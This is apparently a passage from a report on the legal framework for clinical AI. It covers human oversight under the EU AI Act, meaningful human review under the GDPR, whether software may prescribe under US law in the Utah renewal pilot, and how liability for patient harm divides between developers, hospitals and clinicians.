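The AI Act adds further duties for AI that is part of a device, or is itself a device, if an independent body has to assess that device. Article 14 requires developers to design such "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

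- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

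Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. An opioid pump that pauses by itself could therefore comply if nurses understand the pause and can reverse it. The system must also halt in a safe state, which rules out a stop button that leaves a patient without a vital drug.

The duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds because, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests, being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. A developer could meet the duty with a warning in the manual, but it would be better to test whether users catch mistakes.

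The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime, and manufacturers will be able to combine the documents for both laws and have the same body assess compliance with both.

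### When a sign-off counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If such a decision uses health data, it also requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in law for reasons of substantial public interest.

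Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a clinician makes the decision, but European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organization can't avoid the rule by having someone routinely apply the machine's output.

By that standard, the nurse who walked to the bed, refitted the sensor and then approved the lower dose made a decision. A nurse who pressed "approve" after four seconds probably didn't, although the logs would differ only in their times. A high approval rate doesn't show which of these happened, since nurses who checked carefully would also approve most proposals from an accurate system.

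In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice extended the rule to scores. A German credit agency had calculated the probability that people would repay their loans, and the court held that this calculation was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a clinical risk score that staff almost always follow, even if a doctor formally makes the decision.

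It is less clear how Article 22 applies to a pump that pauses for two minutes. A short pause may not affect the patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, while stopping a blood-pressure drug almost certainly would. Someone who chooses an automated insulin pump can give explicit consent, but an unconscious patient can't, so a hospital that wants to automate emergency treatment would need another legal basis.

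### Whether software may prescribe

In a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh ask whether, under federal law, the tool in the Utah pilot is a medical device and whether software may prescribe at all.

On the first, Public Citizen quotes their view that the tool "should probably be considered a device". The FDA's guidance supports them, because software that gives recommendations to patients rather than health professionals doesn't qualify for the exemption. Doctronic's tool questions patients directly, and in later phases no clinician would see a renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The company has argued that its service is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That reasonably describes a doctor approving renewals, but the FDA still regulates the devices doctors use to practise medicine.

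Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy commits misbranding, with possible civil or criminal penalties, if it dispenses a prescription drug without a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law", according to an article quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. Refills also need a prescriber's authorization. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke says the law's plain text means a licensed human.

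Utah could reply that states decide who may prescribe and federal law follows their decision. But the state has waived rules for Doctronic without making its AI a licensed practitioner, and it isn't clear that a waiver is enough. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill suggests that its sponsors doubt current law allows this, though a court could disagree with them.

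The second question hardly matters while a doctor approves every renewal, because a licensed person has authorized the drug. It would become urgent on the first day of phase two, and both Doctronic and pharmacies could be exposed to liability.

The FDA hadn't acted against the pilot when Gerke commented, and private parties can't sue to enforce the Act. If the agency does nothing, the pilot can continue with both questions unresolved. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) finds that states differ in how much they let AI do but expect licensed people to remain accountable for care.

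### Who answers when a patient is harmed

Suppose software reads the wrong patient's record and proposes doubling a morphine infusion. A nurse approves the change in four seconds, and the patient stops breathing.

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a commentary on malpractice insurance, places liability on whoever signs off. Under US law, however, the patient has to show that the nurse did less than a reasonable nurse would have done and that this caused the injury. Approving a wrong proposal isn't negligent if a careful nurse would have approved it too, but an approval made in four seconds would be hard to defend.

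A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also be at fault for sending one nurse 40 approval requests in a night. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that California has decided to hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves at the bedside.

A claim against the developer is often harder to win. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. A developer can also argue that it adequately warned a trained professional, and the approval step strengthens this argument because that professional's decision comes between the software and the injury.

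The EU's new Product Liability Directive largely removes that advantage. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if nobody was negligent, and its liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else's act contributed to the damage. If the software mixed up two patients, a nurse's careless approval wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer might be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

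If a clinician overrides software that is right and the patient is injured, the record will contain the correct warning and the clinician's refusal, which the patient's lawyer can use as evidence. A clinician who knows this may follow advice they doubt. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) delegates backed laws to protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation.

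Complete protection from liability would go too far. A doctor who dismisses a well-tested sepsis alert without looking at the patient is careless, just as they would be if a nurse had raised the alarm. It seems fairer to ask whether the clinician had good reasons for accepting or rejecting the machine's advice. A short note of those reasons would protect a careful doctor better than a rule that clinicians are never liable for agreeing with the machine.

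In designs where no clinician sees the case before the AI acts, an injured patient might have a claim against whoever set the AI's limits, the hospital that chose the system, or the developer. A doctor who agreed to review each action within a day and didn't could be liable for harm that a timely review would have prevented, but not for the original action. Saag reports in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. He describes the company as essentially the prescriber of record, taking on liability that a doctor usually carries. Insurance provides money to compensate patients, but it doesn't determine what a reasonable AI should have noticed.

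### What the medical associations want

In a letter on 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, asked Utah's medical board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe, effective and equitable, with physician oversight and clear accountability. The College argued that agreement with reviewing doctors doesn't by itself establish safety. Evaluators should also look for missed problems, wrongly refused renewals and worse results in underserved groups.

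The college wants physicians to review renewals at the time of the decision, but it also warns that physicians may trust the AI too much. The warning weakens the case for physician review without contradicting it, and the letter doesn't propose a way to measure how well the reviewers check.

The central principle of the AMA's framework for AI agents, released on 13 October, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under the framework, organizations should define what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can perform it, what it may do under which conditions, and who is responsible, and they should keep reviewing the evidence and the AI's authority. The framework isn't binding. It resembles the scope of practice and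 safety case that Liu and Liu propose, and it could allow an AI to act without approval if the evidence supports it.

Some people doubt that physicians should keep approving what AI proposes. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a *JAMA* viewpoint predicting that AI alone will probably outperform physicians at cognitive medical tasks, whether or not the physicians use AI. The head of an AI health company and the founder of a venture capital firm helped write the viewpoint. If the prediction is right for a particular task, legally requiring a physician's approval for it would make patients worse off.

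### Whether approval moves the risk to the clinician

US law gives some support to Toro-Tobon and colleagues' charge that the clinician's sign-off shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. A developer can avoid device regulation by giving the clinician a way to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and can then point to the clinician's decision if a patient sues. The clinician didn't build the software, often can't inspect it, and may not have chosen to use it.

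The case for keeping a clinician answerable is that someone at the bedside can learn things about the patient that the developer can't. Patients also need a person who can explain what happened and change the treatment. If nobody on the ward had to answer for the decision, staff would have less reason to check the machine's proposal against the patient's condition.

This is a good reason to hold the clinician responsible for what they could reasonably have seen and done, but not for a fault hidden in the software. Under the AMA's similar framework, as Kallur summarizes it, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the morphine example, the developer would answer for confusing two patients, the hospital for the flood of requests, and the nurse for approving a doubled dose without checking the patient's name or breathing.

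Dividing liability this way works only if the records show what each party could have done. If a log records only "approved by nurse", the nurse looks responsible, because the log omits the 39 other requests and what the screen displayed. A contract can also undo the division, for example by requiring the hospital to cover the vendor's legal costs. A hospital should therefore refuse to accept liability for defects it can't detect, and should keep the records that would show where a mistake began.
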